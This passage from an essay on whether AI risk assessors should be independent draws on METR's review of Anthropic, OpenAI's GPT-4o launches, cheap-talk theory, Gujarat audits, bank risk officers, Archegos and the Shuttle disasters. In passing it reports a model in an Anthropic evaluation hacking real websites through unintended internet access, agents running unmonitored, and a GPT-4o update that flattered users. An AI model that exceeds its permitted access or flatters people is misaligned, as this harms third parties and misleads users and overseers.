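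But METR also made a narrower claim about the earlier date. After reading the public and private versions of the August report and other internal data, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it. In the November review, METR says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Because that judgement is about the July models, newer models can't account for it, although they may have helped METR see the change in the trend more clearly than anyone could have at the time.

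METR's complaint concerns what Anthropic told the public. McCandlish, who shares the release decision, wrote on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own, which suggests he wasn't badly misinformed, at least by November. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received a fuller version of the August report than the public did. If that version put the speed-up near 2, only outsiders got the softer wording, but if it didn't, the directors may have been misled too. A veto wouldn't fix either problem, but an outsider with the right to publish could correct the public account, and someone who reports directly to the board could correct what the directors hear.

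Independence alone would not have produced a better estimate. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Both were further from METR's eventual figure than Anthropic was. Both changed their minds after METR spent 11 weeks with internal scores and training data and conducted about 15 interviews.

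Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on them, but it couldn't publish the missing evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from the company's directors.

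On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it conceded nothing about August. Anthropic may have changed its forecast since August, or METR's report or the legal duties of a listing may have prompted it to say what it already believed. As Rodriguez notes, the company hadn't yet said what it would do in response, only that it was evaluating the implications.

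### Problems that nobody had reported

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings, explains that Anthropic then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

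Anyone who approved a release during those months believed that a protection was working when part of it wasn't. Nobody had found the problem, so there was no warning for a manager to remove from a summary. An assessor without shares in the company who read the same documents would have made the same mistake. Finding the problem would have required testing the filters in use, for example by sending prohibited requests every week through each route customers use to reach the models and checking that the filters stopped them. Internal auditors could do that without any power over launches.

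Anthropic also failed to notice that, in one of its own evaluations, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz writes in his commentary on the August report that Anthropic found this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. He asks how far the company's monitoring should be trusted when it missed something on that scale. Executives who heard that the tests had run safely would have believed it, and the people telling them presumably would have believed it too.

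Anthropic published both cases, which also counts in its favour. It also disclosed that it had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and unrestricted, and that it had used training methods that may make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. The disclosures show that the risk staff did not hide everything embarrassing. It may still be easier to admit a past mistake, which the company can say it has fixed, than to admit that the next model is too dangerous to release.

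### Two launches of GPT-4o

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week before the model's launch that May. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough time to complete the tests, but that doing them so quickly wasn't the best approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

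Nothing in that account suggests that testers gave executives false results. The executives controlled the launch date, so they knew how little time the testers had. But the tests may have been too short to find everything, so the executives may still have been misinformed about the model. An independent reporting line would have helped only if it came with control over the length of the tests.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days. The company wrote the following month that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

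The testers' doubts reached the decision-makers at OpenAI, who gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Independent testers might have expressed the same doubts more forcefully, but they would still have had only an impression to set against measured results. With a veto, they could have delayed the update until someone had built a test for flattery. OpenAI adopted a milder remedy, promising to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative.

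More recent criticism from inside OpenAI also concerns what the company does with its information. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough and that the remedy had to include changes to their culture. Mowshowitz thinks the report Robinson led on OpenAI's Astra model already contained ample evidence of serious trouble, in which case more accurate reports would have changed little.

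### Records that would settle the question

Companies already hold much of the evidence that could show how often risk assessments are distorted, including earlier drafts and raw test results. Reviewers could list every change between drafts that made a model look safer or more dangerous. Finding that most changes made the model look safer would prove little, since good editing removes false alarms. The reviewers would also need to check both versions of each passage against the raw results, without knowing which came first, and judge which was more accurate. If they preferred the earlier version for most of the changes that made the model look safer, that would be strong evidence of distortion. METR's access to Anthropic's internal critique in 2025 suggests that such a study is feasible.

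The private version of the August report and any forecasts Anthropic had made by July would be the most useful documents for resolving the dispute over acceleration. METR has seen the private version and some forecasts of a future model's results. If Anthropic already expected in July to make two years of progress in one year, its August conclusion would be hard to defend. If its forecasts rose sharply only when Models 3 and 4 arrived, the company would mostly have been reporting what it believed at the time.

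A comparison made before a release would be better still. The company could give its own assessors and a group of outsiders the same model, raw results and number of weeks, and ask each group for the probability that the model would cross a stated threshold. After 20 or 30 such predictions, the company could see which group was more accurate and whether its employees' errors mostly made the models look safer. It would also need to record what each group told the executives and what the executives decided, so that a later reviewer could tell whether they ignored a warning or never received it.

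## What theory and experiments say about independent assessors

Until a developer runs a comparison like that, the best evidence on whether independent assessors report more accurately comes from outside AI. Economists have worked out how much an adviser will reveal to someone who wants a different decision. Their theory also addresses whether a truthful assessor needs authority over the decision. Other researchers have tested how auditors behave when a different party hires and pays them.

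### How much a biased adviser reveals

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed an adviser who knows a fact that the decision-maker needs. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it but knows the adviser's bias. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser then reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The decision-maker can learn more when the two people's aims are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof of the result about ranges, and the result stands.

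Suppose the danger of an AI model, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The executives want a level of restriction equal to x. The assessor is more cautious and wants x + b. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the restriction it wanted and the one it got, so a gap of 0.2 is four times as bad as a gap of 0.1.

If b = 0.1 and the executives believed every number, an assessor who found a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the restriction the assessor wanted. The executives would learn to subtract 0.1, the assessor would add more to compensate, and the numbers would become meaningless.

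The assessor can still credibly say "low" or "high" if the border between them is at 0.3. Executives who hear "low" choose 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high" choose 0.65, the middle of the upper range. An assessor who finds a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a restriction of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The assessor prefers 0.15 when the danger is below the border and 0.65 when it is above, and so has no reason to lie. A third range doesn't fit, because each range has to be 4b, or 0.4, wider than the one below it, and the widths of three such ranges would add up to more than 1, the length of the scale.

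Choosing the middle of a range of width w gives an average squared error of w²/12. The danger falls in the lower range 30% of the time and in the upper range 70% of the time, so the executives' expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without any report, they would always choose 0.5 and their expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. Even this crude report therefore reduces the expected loss by more than 60%.

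With b = 0.3, the upper range would have to be 1.2 wider than the lower one, which is impossible. The assessor's reports then carry no information, and the executives lose 0.083. The tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* describes the general pattern, in which the number of ranges falls as the adviser's bias grows, until only one is left.

The direction of the bias determines which reports are most informative. For an assessor who leans towards launching, with b = −0.1, the border between "low" and "high" moves to 0.7. A report of "high" narrows the danger to between 0.7 and 1, but "low" could mean anything up to 0.7. Executives should therefore take a warning from an enthusiastic product team very seriously, and they learn much less from its reassurance.

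### Letting the assessor decide

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares taking an adviser's advice with handing the adviser the decision. An assessor who sets the restriction has nothing to gain from hiding the danger. The assessor always chooses x + b, where x is the restriction the executives would want if they knew the danger and b is how much more restriction the assessor prefers. The executives therefore always lose b². If b is 0.1, they lose 0.01, about a third of what they lose by listening to advice. If b is 0.3, they lose 0.09, slightly more than the 0.083 they lose by ignoring the assessor and guessing.

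Dessein concludes that a decision-maker should hand over control unless the conflict is large compared with their own uncertainty. In the example, the two options are equally good when b is about 0.29. Executives who know little about a model's dangers should therefore be fairly willing, in their own interest, to let a somewhat more cautious assessor decide.

Dessein found that a decision-maker should sometimes hand control to an intermediary. With b = 0.3, suppose a board committee wants x + 0.15, halfway between what the executives and the assessor want. Because the committee is closer to the assessor's view than the executives are, the assessor can credibly tell it which of two ranges x falls in. If the committee decides, the executives' expected loss falls to about 0.066, which is lower than if either the executives or the assessor decided.

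Dessein also considered letting the decision-maker keep a veto over the adviser's choice. This veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict between the two is extreme. An assessor who fears being overruled may choose whatever the executives will accept, so the choice reflects less of what the assessor knows. This result counts against making a risk function's decisions easy to override, but it doesn't directly address a risk officer's veto over a launch.

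Companies can also divide authority. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, studied two connected decisions. Giving the adviser control of one decision can improve the advice on the other if the two are complementary, meaning that each measure is worth more when the company also takes the other. Wide release and close monitoring are probably complementary, so an assessor who controls monitoring might be more candid about release. When one measure can replace the other, as filters can sometimes replace a delay, sharing control makes communication worse.

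### Whose decision should improve

Dessein judges each arrangement by how well it serves the decision-maker's aims, but the public may want something else. Suppose the public and an independent assessor want a restriction of x, while the executives and the product team want x − 0.1. The table applies the same calculation to the public's loss.

| Who assesses | Who decides | Public's expected loss |
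|---|---|---|
| Product team | Executives | 0.010 |
| Independent assessor | Executives | 0.041 |
| Product team | Board with the public's aims | 0.031 |
| Independent assessor | Board with the public's aims | 0 |
| Independent assessor | Independent assessor | 0 |

The product team wants the same thing as the executives, so it tells them everything. The executives are perfectly informed but still choose too little restriction. So even if a chief executive hears the truth from the safety staff, as Anthropic's may well do, that doesn't show that the public is safe.

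Replacing the team with an independent adviser makes the public worse off in this example. The executives favour launching as much as before, but now have poorer information because they can't fully believe an assessor who no longer shares their aims. Independence helps when the report goes to a board or regulator that shares the public's aims, or when the assessor has authority.

The zeros in the table assume a perfect assessor. If the assessor instead wanted x + 0.1, and so was as much too cautious as the executives are too lenient, letting the assessor decide would leave the public with a loss of 0.01, the same as under the product team and executives. Anyone who proposes giving assessors authority therefore has to believe that assessors' aims are closer to the public's than executives' aims are.

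### Launch decisions, hard evidence and effort

When a launch is a yes-or-no decision, as real launches often are, an assessor can get the outcome they want every time without formal power. Suppose the executives will launch if they expect the danger to be below 0.6, and the assessor would launch only below 0.5. An assessor who says "wait" reveals only that the danger is between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average. The executives therefore wait, even if the true figure is 0.55 and they would have launched had they known it.

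Now suppose the executives would accept any danger below 0.8. They launch whatever the assessor says, because an average danger of 0.75 is acceptable to them. A veto would change nothing in the first case. In the second, it would stop half of all launches, but the executives would refuse to grant it because they do better by always launching.

Crawford and Sobel's adviser also has no evidence to show. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with theories of checkable information, in which an adviser can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. An executive who knows the testers ran eight tests but sees only seven results can assume the worst about the eighth. Raw test logs are evidence of this kind, so an independent adviser with access to them should do better than the table suggests. But a judgement that a near miss ought to count as a success is harder to check.

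The theory also assumes that the adviser already knows the danger, whereas an AI assessor has to spend weeks looking for it. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015), information takes effort to collect, and the adviser chooses how much to collect. A biased adviser then reports everything they know but investigates less closely. A board that compared such an assessor's report with their records would find no discrepancy, so it would have to ask which tests the assessor could have run but didn't.

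### Paying two people to disagree

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two investigators with opposite goals can uncover more than one impartial investigator. The argument applies when an organisation can reward investigators for the decision that follows from their work but can't easily measure the work itself. Neutrality may therefore not be the best quality in an investigator when the difficulty is getting someone to look for evidence.

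Suppose a company is considering a limited release of a model. It will cancel the release if it finds only evidence of danger, and release the model widely if it finds only evidence of safety. If it finds both or neither, it will go ahead with the limited release. A search for either kind of evidence has a 50% chance of success. The company pays one impartial investigator $10,000 if their findings change the plan.

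An investigator who searches for only one kind of evidence has a 50% chance of the reward. Searching for both kinds also gives a 50% chance, because a quarter of the time the investigator finds both, and then the findings cancel out, the plan stays the same and there is no reward. The second search adds work without raising the chance of the reward, so the investigator skips it.

Now the company hires two advocates and pays each $10,000 if the decision goes their way. If both search, each wins whenever they find something and the other doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. Each search is therefore worth $2,500 to the person doing it, and both will search if the work costs them less than that.

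*Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that also reward the information people provide. It finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents and that the decision-maker prefers to use partisans on opposing sides.

At an AI company, a well-funded product team already argues for launching. On this argument, the company might learn more by rewarding a second team for finding reasons to wait than by asking everyone to be balanced. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team already does some of this work.

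Advocates may hide evidence that helps the other side, so each side needs access to the other's raw results. They also need a judge whom either side can persuade. Executives who already want to launch make poor judges, however good the team arguing against launch is.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories have to commission a yearly environmental audit, and they choose and pay the auditor themselves. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to withdraw certification from auditors who filed false reports.

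Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat at random into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers made four changes over two years:

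- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was often too little to cover the cost of taking the readings.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks or so.
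- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The gap between the auditors' and engineers' results was largest for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the engineers found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had made them up.

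The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report false compliance, though about 5% of readings were still false. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

The plants also became cleaner. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants were also the most likely to face the regulator's harshest measures (closure warnings and power cuts). It imposed these in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

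The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for any one part, because Duflo and colleagues changed assignment, pay and checking together and say they can't separate the effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. A reform that made auditors independent of the plants without checking their readings might have achieved much less. The researchers also measured only two years, and warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

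Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams inside a single credit rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the size of the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This is some evidence that a separate team can be more accurate even under the same employer, though the analysts were not randomly assigned to teams.

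### Bias that auditors don't notice

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their figures were false, but someone assessing an AI system who settles a dozen ambiguous results in favour of a launch may sincerely believe each judgement. Crawford and Sobel's model describes such a person poorly, because the adviser in their model knows the truth and chooses what to reveal.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgement. Some imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and the others that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but these auditors had reason to be careful, because they had all recently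 come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form they signed had the words "independence and bias" in its title.

In a second experiment, 112 people who weren't professional auditors negotiated the sale of a company, half of them as buyers or sellers and half as their agents. Each agent also gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, although those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Because they didn't know how biased they were, they couldn't correct for it, even with a bonus for accuracy.

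Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for future work. These pay schemes made no significant difference to their private estimates. In a third experiment, all agents received a fixed fee, and those working for sellers still gave much higher values than those working for buyers.

These results suggest that paying AI assessors only in cash may not make them impartial. Being on one side was enough to bias people who gained nothing from that side's success. But only 56 people acted as agents in each experiment, and their pay varied by only a few dollars, so the results can't show that shares worth millions are harmless. The participants also faced no penalty for wrong answers, and some may have kept their private estimates close to what they had already said publicly.

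An assessor's bias can also grow over time. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year, then feels pressure to defend that decision when the client goes slightly further the next. After a few years, the auditor is helping to conceal something they would never have accepted at the start. An assessor who approved one AI model despite a gap in the evidence could come under the same pressure when its successor has a larger gap.

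The 2006 article warns that disclosing a conflict of interest may not help. Advisers sometimes give more biased advice once the listener knows about the conflict, and listeners find it hard to discount the advice by the right amount. A Risk Report that listed its authors' shareholdings would therefore be more open but not necessarily more accurate.

Some of the article's remedies, such as a fixed term and appointment by a committee of the board, match the protections already proposed for a head of risk. The article also proposes that a different firm take over after each term, that auditors be barred from jobs with companies they have audited, and that they make their own assessments instead of approving the client's figures. The 2010 experiment gives little support to the last proposal. Some auditors valued the accounts themselves before seeing the company's version, and this had no significant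 effect on how often they approved it.

### What carries over to AI

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's problems to the fact that companies hire, pay and can fire their own auditors. The Gujarat reform took all three powers away from companies and reporting improved greatly, so independence is possible in some settings. But the reform mainly stopped auditors from inventing measurements, and nothing public suggests that invented measurements are common at the leading AI developers. METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly found too much confidence in real evidence. Making AI assessors independent would therefore probably reduce false reports by far less than 80%.

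Developers could fairly easily use the same repeat checks for automated tests. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same model within two weeks, and assessors could earn a bonus when the results agreed. Large trials with human volunteers would be too slow and expensive to repeat often. Inspectors can't directly measure a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, so bonuses could reward accuracy about test results much sooner than accuracy about the risk itself.

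Ambiguous results need a different remedy, because a bonus doesn't correct a bias that people can't see in themselves. Someone outside the launch team could grade near misses without knowing the danger threshold or how close the model is to it, so they couldn't tell which grade would allow the launch.

Random assignment would also be harder for frontier AI. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat study each year, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. An evaluator would soon return to the same company, so it would probably want to stay on good terms with that company.

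None of these experiments gave an assessor the power to make the final decision, so the case for authority rests much more on theory than the case for independence does. Arthur Andersen is one real example of what can happen when assessors lack that power. The firm had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but according to the 2006 article by Moore and colleagues, the firm's most senior leaders overruled the group's recommendations about Enron's accounts.

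## What independent risk functions did in banks, spaceflight and aircraft certification

For decades, banks have employed people to check on their traders, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis allowed researchers to compare how well this worked. NASA and the American aircraft industry offer fewer cases, but investigators have reconstructed them in great detail.

### Banks with stronger risk officers

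Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. They scored each company annually on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

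Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. That would reduce the average tail risk from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher returns during it. These banks seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled more fully for bank size.

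The link between stronger risk functions and lower tail risk may partly reflect a bank's general caution, since a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments. Consistent with this, banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and did no more than other banks to strengthen them. But the link remained when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself in other years, so lasting differences in attitude can't explain all of it. A bank could still become more cautious and promote its risk officer at the same time. Their further tests suggest that this doesn't fully explain the link either, though they acknowledge that the effect of growing caution is very hard to separate from the effect of a stronger risk function.

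The score also measures the risk officer's status more than the officer's independence. A bank scores higher if it pays its risk officer well, but the score doesn't reflect who can dismiss the officer or whether the officer can stop a trade.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether a bank's performance was related to whom its risk officer reported to. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and profitability during the crisis than the others in the sample, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most other arrangements, such as having a board risk committee, made no clear difference.

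This is the most direct evidence from banking that the reporting line matters, but the sample is small. Aebi and colleagues had basic data on 372 banks but knew the reporting lines of only 85, mostly larger ones. They also couldn't rule out that boards which wanted to hear directly from the risk officer were more careful in other ways. They point out that a strong risk officer can reduce profits in good times. A bank that took less risk in 2005 would have earned less than its rivals, so its shareholders might have considered the officer a burden.

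### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something closer to an experiment, because some banks already met its requirements while others had to change. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared these two groups using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It also compared banks just above each size threshold with similar banks just below it, which didn't have to comply. Neither the committee nor the risk officer significantly reduced risk. One comparison weakly suggested that adding a risk officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the two requirements don't seem to have been the reason.

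The law required the risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't tell from public filings whether officers did so, or whether they had the required experience. They therefore tested the effect of requiring a bank to create the post, which it can do by giving somebody a title. AI companies could likewise set up the internal teams they promised in the White House Accord in name only.

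Appointing a chief risk officer might lead a bank to take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to make more use of the newest and riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets), but not of the safer kinds.

The researchers offer two explanations. Many risk experts had won their new positions by promising to raise profits for a given amount of risk, and they saw complex derivatives as a good way to do so. Pernell also suggests, in a University of Toronto article, that other managers may have policed themselves less because they took a senior risk post as a sign that somebody else was handling the danger. A bank that planned to expand in derivatives would also have had reason to hire a risk officer first, so the appointment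 may not have caused all of the increase.

These studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The favourable results concern officers with high status or direct access to the board, while the unfavourable ones mostly concern whether the post existed. A frontier developer that appointed a risk officer to help it launch more models at an acceptable level of risk might have the problem that Pernell and colleagues describe.

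### Why independence fails on a trading floor

*Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, uses a simple model to work out when an independent risk manager can restrain a trader. The trader proposes one of two investments, and the risk manager approves or rejects it. The trader earns a bonus if the investment makes money but loses nothing if it fails, and so leans towards the investment with the larger possible gain.

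Suppose that, based on the evidence, a cautious investment has a 70% chance of making money and a risky one has a 30% chance. The risk manager, who gains equally from the success of either, approves the cautious investment 70% of the time and the risky one 30% of the time. The trader earns a bonus only if the investment is approved and makes money. If the cautious investment's bonus is $100,000, proposing it earns the trader 0.7 × 0.7 × $100,000, or $49,000, on average. Proposing the risky one earns an average of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of its bonus. The trader therefore proposes the cautious investment unless the risky one's bonus is above about $544,000. Without a risk manager, the trader would choose the risky investment once its bonus exceeded about $233,000.

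A bank can undo this protection by paying its traders still larger bonuses for big gains, or through the risk manager's own pay. A risk manager who stands to gain twice as much from the risky investment as from the cautious one approves the risky one 60% of the time. The trader then switches at about $272,000, so the risk manager makes little difference.

Weak evidence has a similar effect. If the two investments have chances of 60% and 40%, a risk manager with neutral pay approves them 60% and 40% of the time, and the trader switches at $225,000. The risk manager is as independent as before but has less reason to prefer one proposal to the other.

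The trader can also offer the risk manager favours, such as help getting a better-paid job on the trading side. Landier and colleagues show that such offers can undermine a pay scheme for risk managers that would otherwise work well, and that this becomes more likely as the gap between what the trader and the risk manager can gain widens. They cite Société Générale, a French bank that lost $7.7 billion through Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised trades. Its internal inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee who processed his transactions. A frontier developer might prevent such job offers by barring its risk staff from later jobs in product teams, though that would also make the risk jobs harder to fill.

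One proposed remedy is a higher capital charge on investments that the evidence counts against. If a risky investment uses up more of the bank's limited capital, the risk manager has a stronger reason to reject it. In the model, a large enough charge always works. In practice, somebody has to set the charge, and UBS, a Swiss bank with large losses in the crisis, had let its traders borrow at low rates that didn't depend on how they used the money.

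### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, couldn't cover its losses. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, along with a great deal of borrowed money. Four directors and an outside law firm investigated, and their findings appear in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

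The bank's credit risk department, which was separate from the trading business, set limits on how much the bank could lose on Archegos. One limit was $20 million, but by August 2020 the estimated exposure was nearly $530 million. Risk staff paid less attention to that estimate because they had begun to distrust it after the bank changed the calculation. Archegos had also exceeded a second limit, which allowed a loss of $250 million in a simulated market crash; by late July, the simulated loss was $828 million.

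The trading business asked the department to replace the crash with a milder simulation called "Bad Week". The department agreed, but even in that simulation Archegos was at nearly twice the limit. A few months later, the department lowered Archegos's credit rating while raising both limits, to $50 million and $500 million. The bank's own guidance capped the first of those limits at $10 million for a client with the new rating.

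Some risk staff did object. The analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor that a salesman was running the trading business's own risk team. The salesman had looked after the Archegos account for years. In February 2021, the risk department wanted Archegos to put up another $1 billion as security. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and settled for $500 million. Around the same time, software engineers told the head of the business's risk team that the rules already covering Archegos's other account would require $3 billion more. The investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure to the risk department.

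A committee of senior managers at Credit Suisse discussed Archegos twice. In September 2020, it set no deadline for bringing the client back within its limits. On 8 March 2021, it decided to ask Archegos for $250 million if negotiations were still making no progress a week later, but the bank never collected the money. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid $2.4 billion back to Archegos, with the risk department's approval. The group's chief risk officer couldn't recall hearing of Archegos until 24 March, two days before it defaulted.

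The risk department had a separate reporting line, the authority to set limits, and financial information about Archegos that the traders couldn't see. But it was short of experienced staff, and senior risk managers gave their junior colleagues little support. They also worried about losing the client, which should have been the traders' concern. Above all, exceeding a limit led only to another discussion, during which Archegos could keep adding to its positions. If a breach had blocked new trades until a senior executive agreed in writing to continue, the chief risk officer would probably have heard about Archegos in the summer of 2020.

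Other banks had charged Archegos more and raised their demands as its positions grew. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street rivals. It later removed nine executives, recovered about $70 million in pay and punished 23 people in all. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* recounts that British and American regulators also criticised how the bank ran the business, but their reports came after the loss.

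### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals in the boosters stiffened in the cold, and the engineers didn't want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest flight so far. NASA managers disputed the evidence on a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the advice over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

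The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that the officials who gave the final approval hadn't known about the engineers' advice against launching. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call where the engineers gave that advice. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, safety staff reported to the managers whose work they checked.

The engineers had the expertise and the data, but they had no way to reach the people who decided and no power to hold the launch. Their employer, Thiokol, also wanted to keep NASA's business. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night its engineers had to show that it was unsafe.

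NASA then set up a safety office at headquarters that reported to the agency's head. Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but mission managers didn't pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing all seven people aboard.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the mission managers' meetings but said little. NASA's headquarters safety office could advise, but it didn't command the Shuttle's safety staff, who depended on the Shuttle programme for their funding. NASA had improved the safety reporting line at the top of the agency after the Challenger accident, but the programme still controlled this funding and could waive technical requirements for itself.

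The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a Shuttle was ready to fly. The power over anomalies was important because foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

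NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer in 2005, who delegated it to senior engineers outside the programmes. From 2006, the agency moved much of it to its regional centres and divided it between engineering, safety and crew health. This brought the people who held it closer to the work, but also placed many of them under centre directors, whose centres rely on the big programmes for much of their activity.

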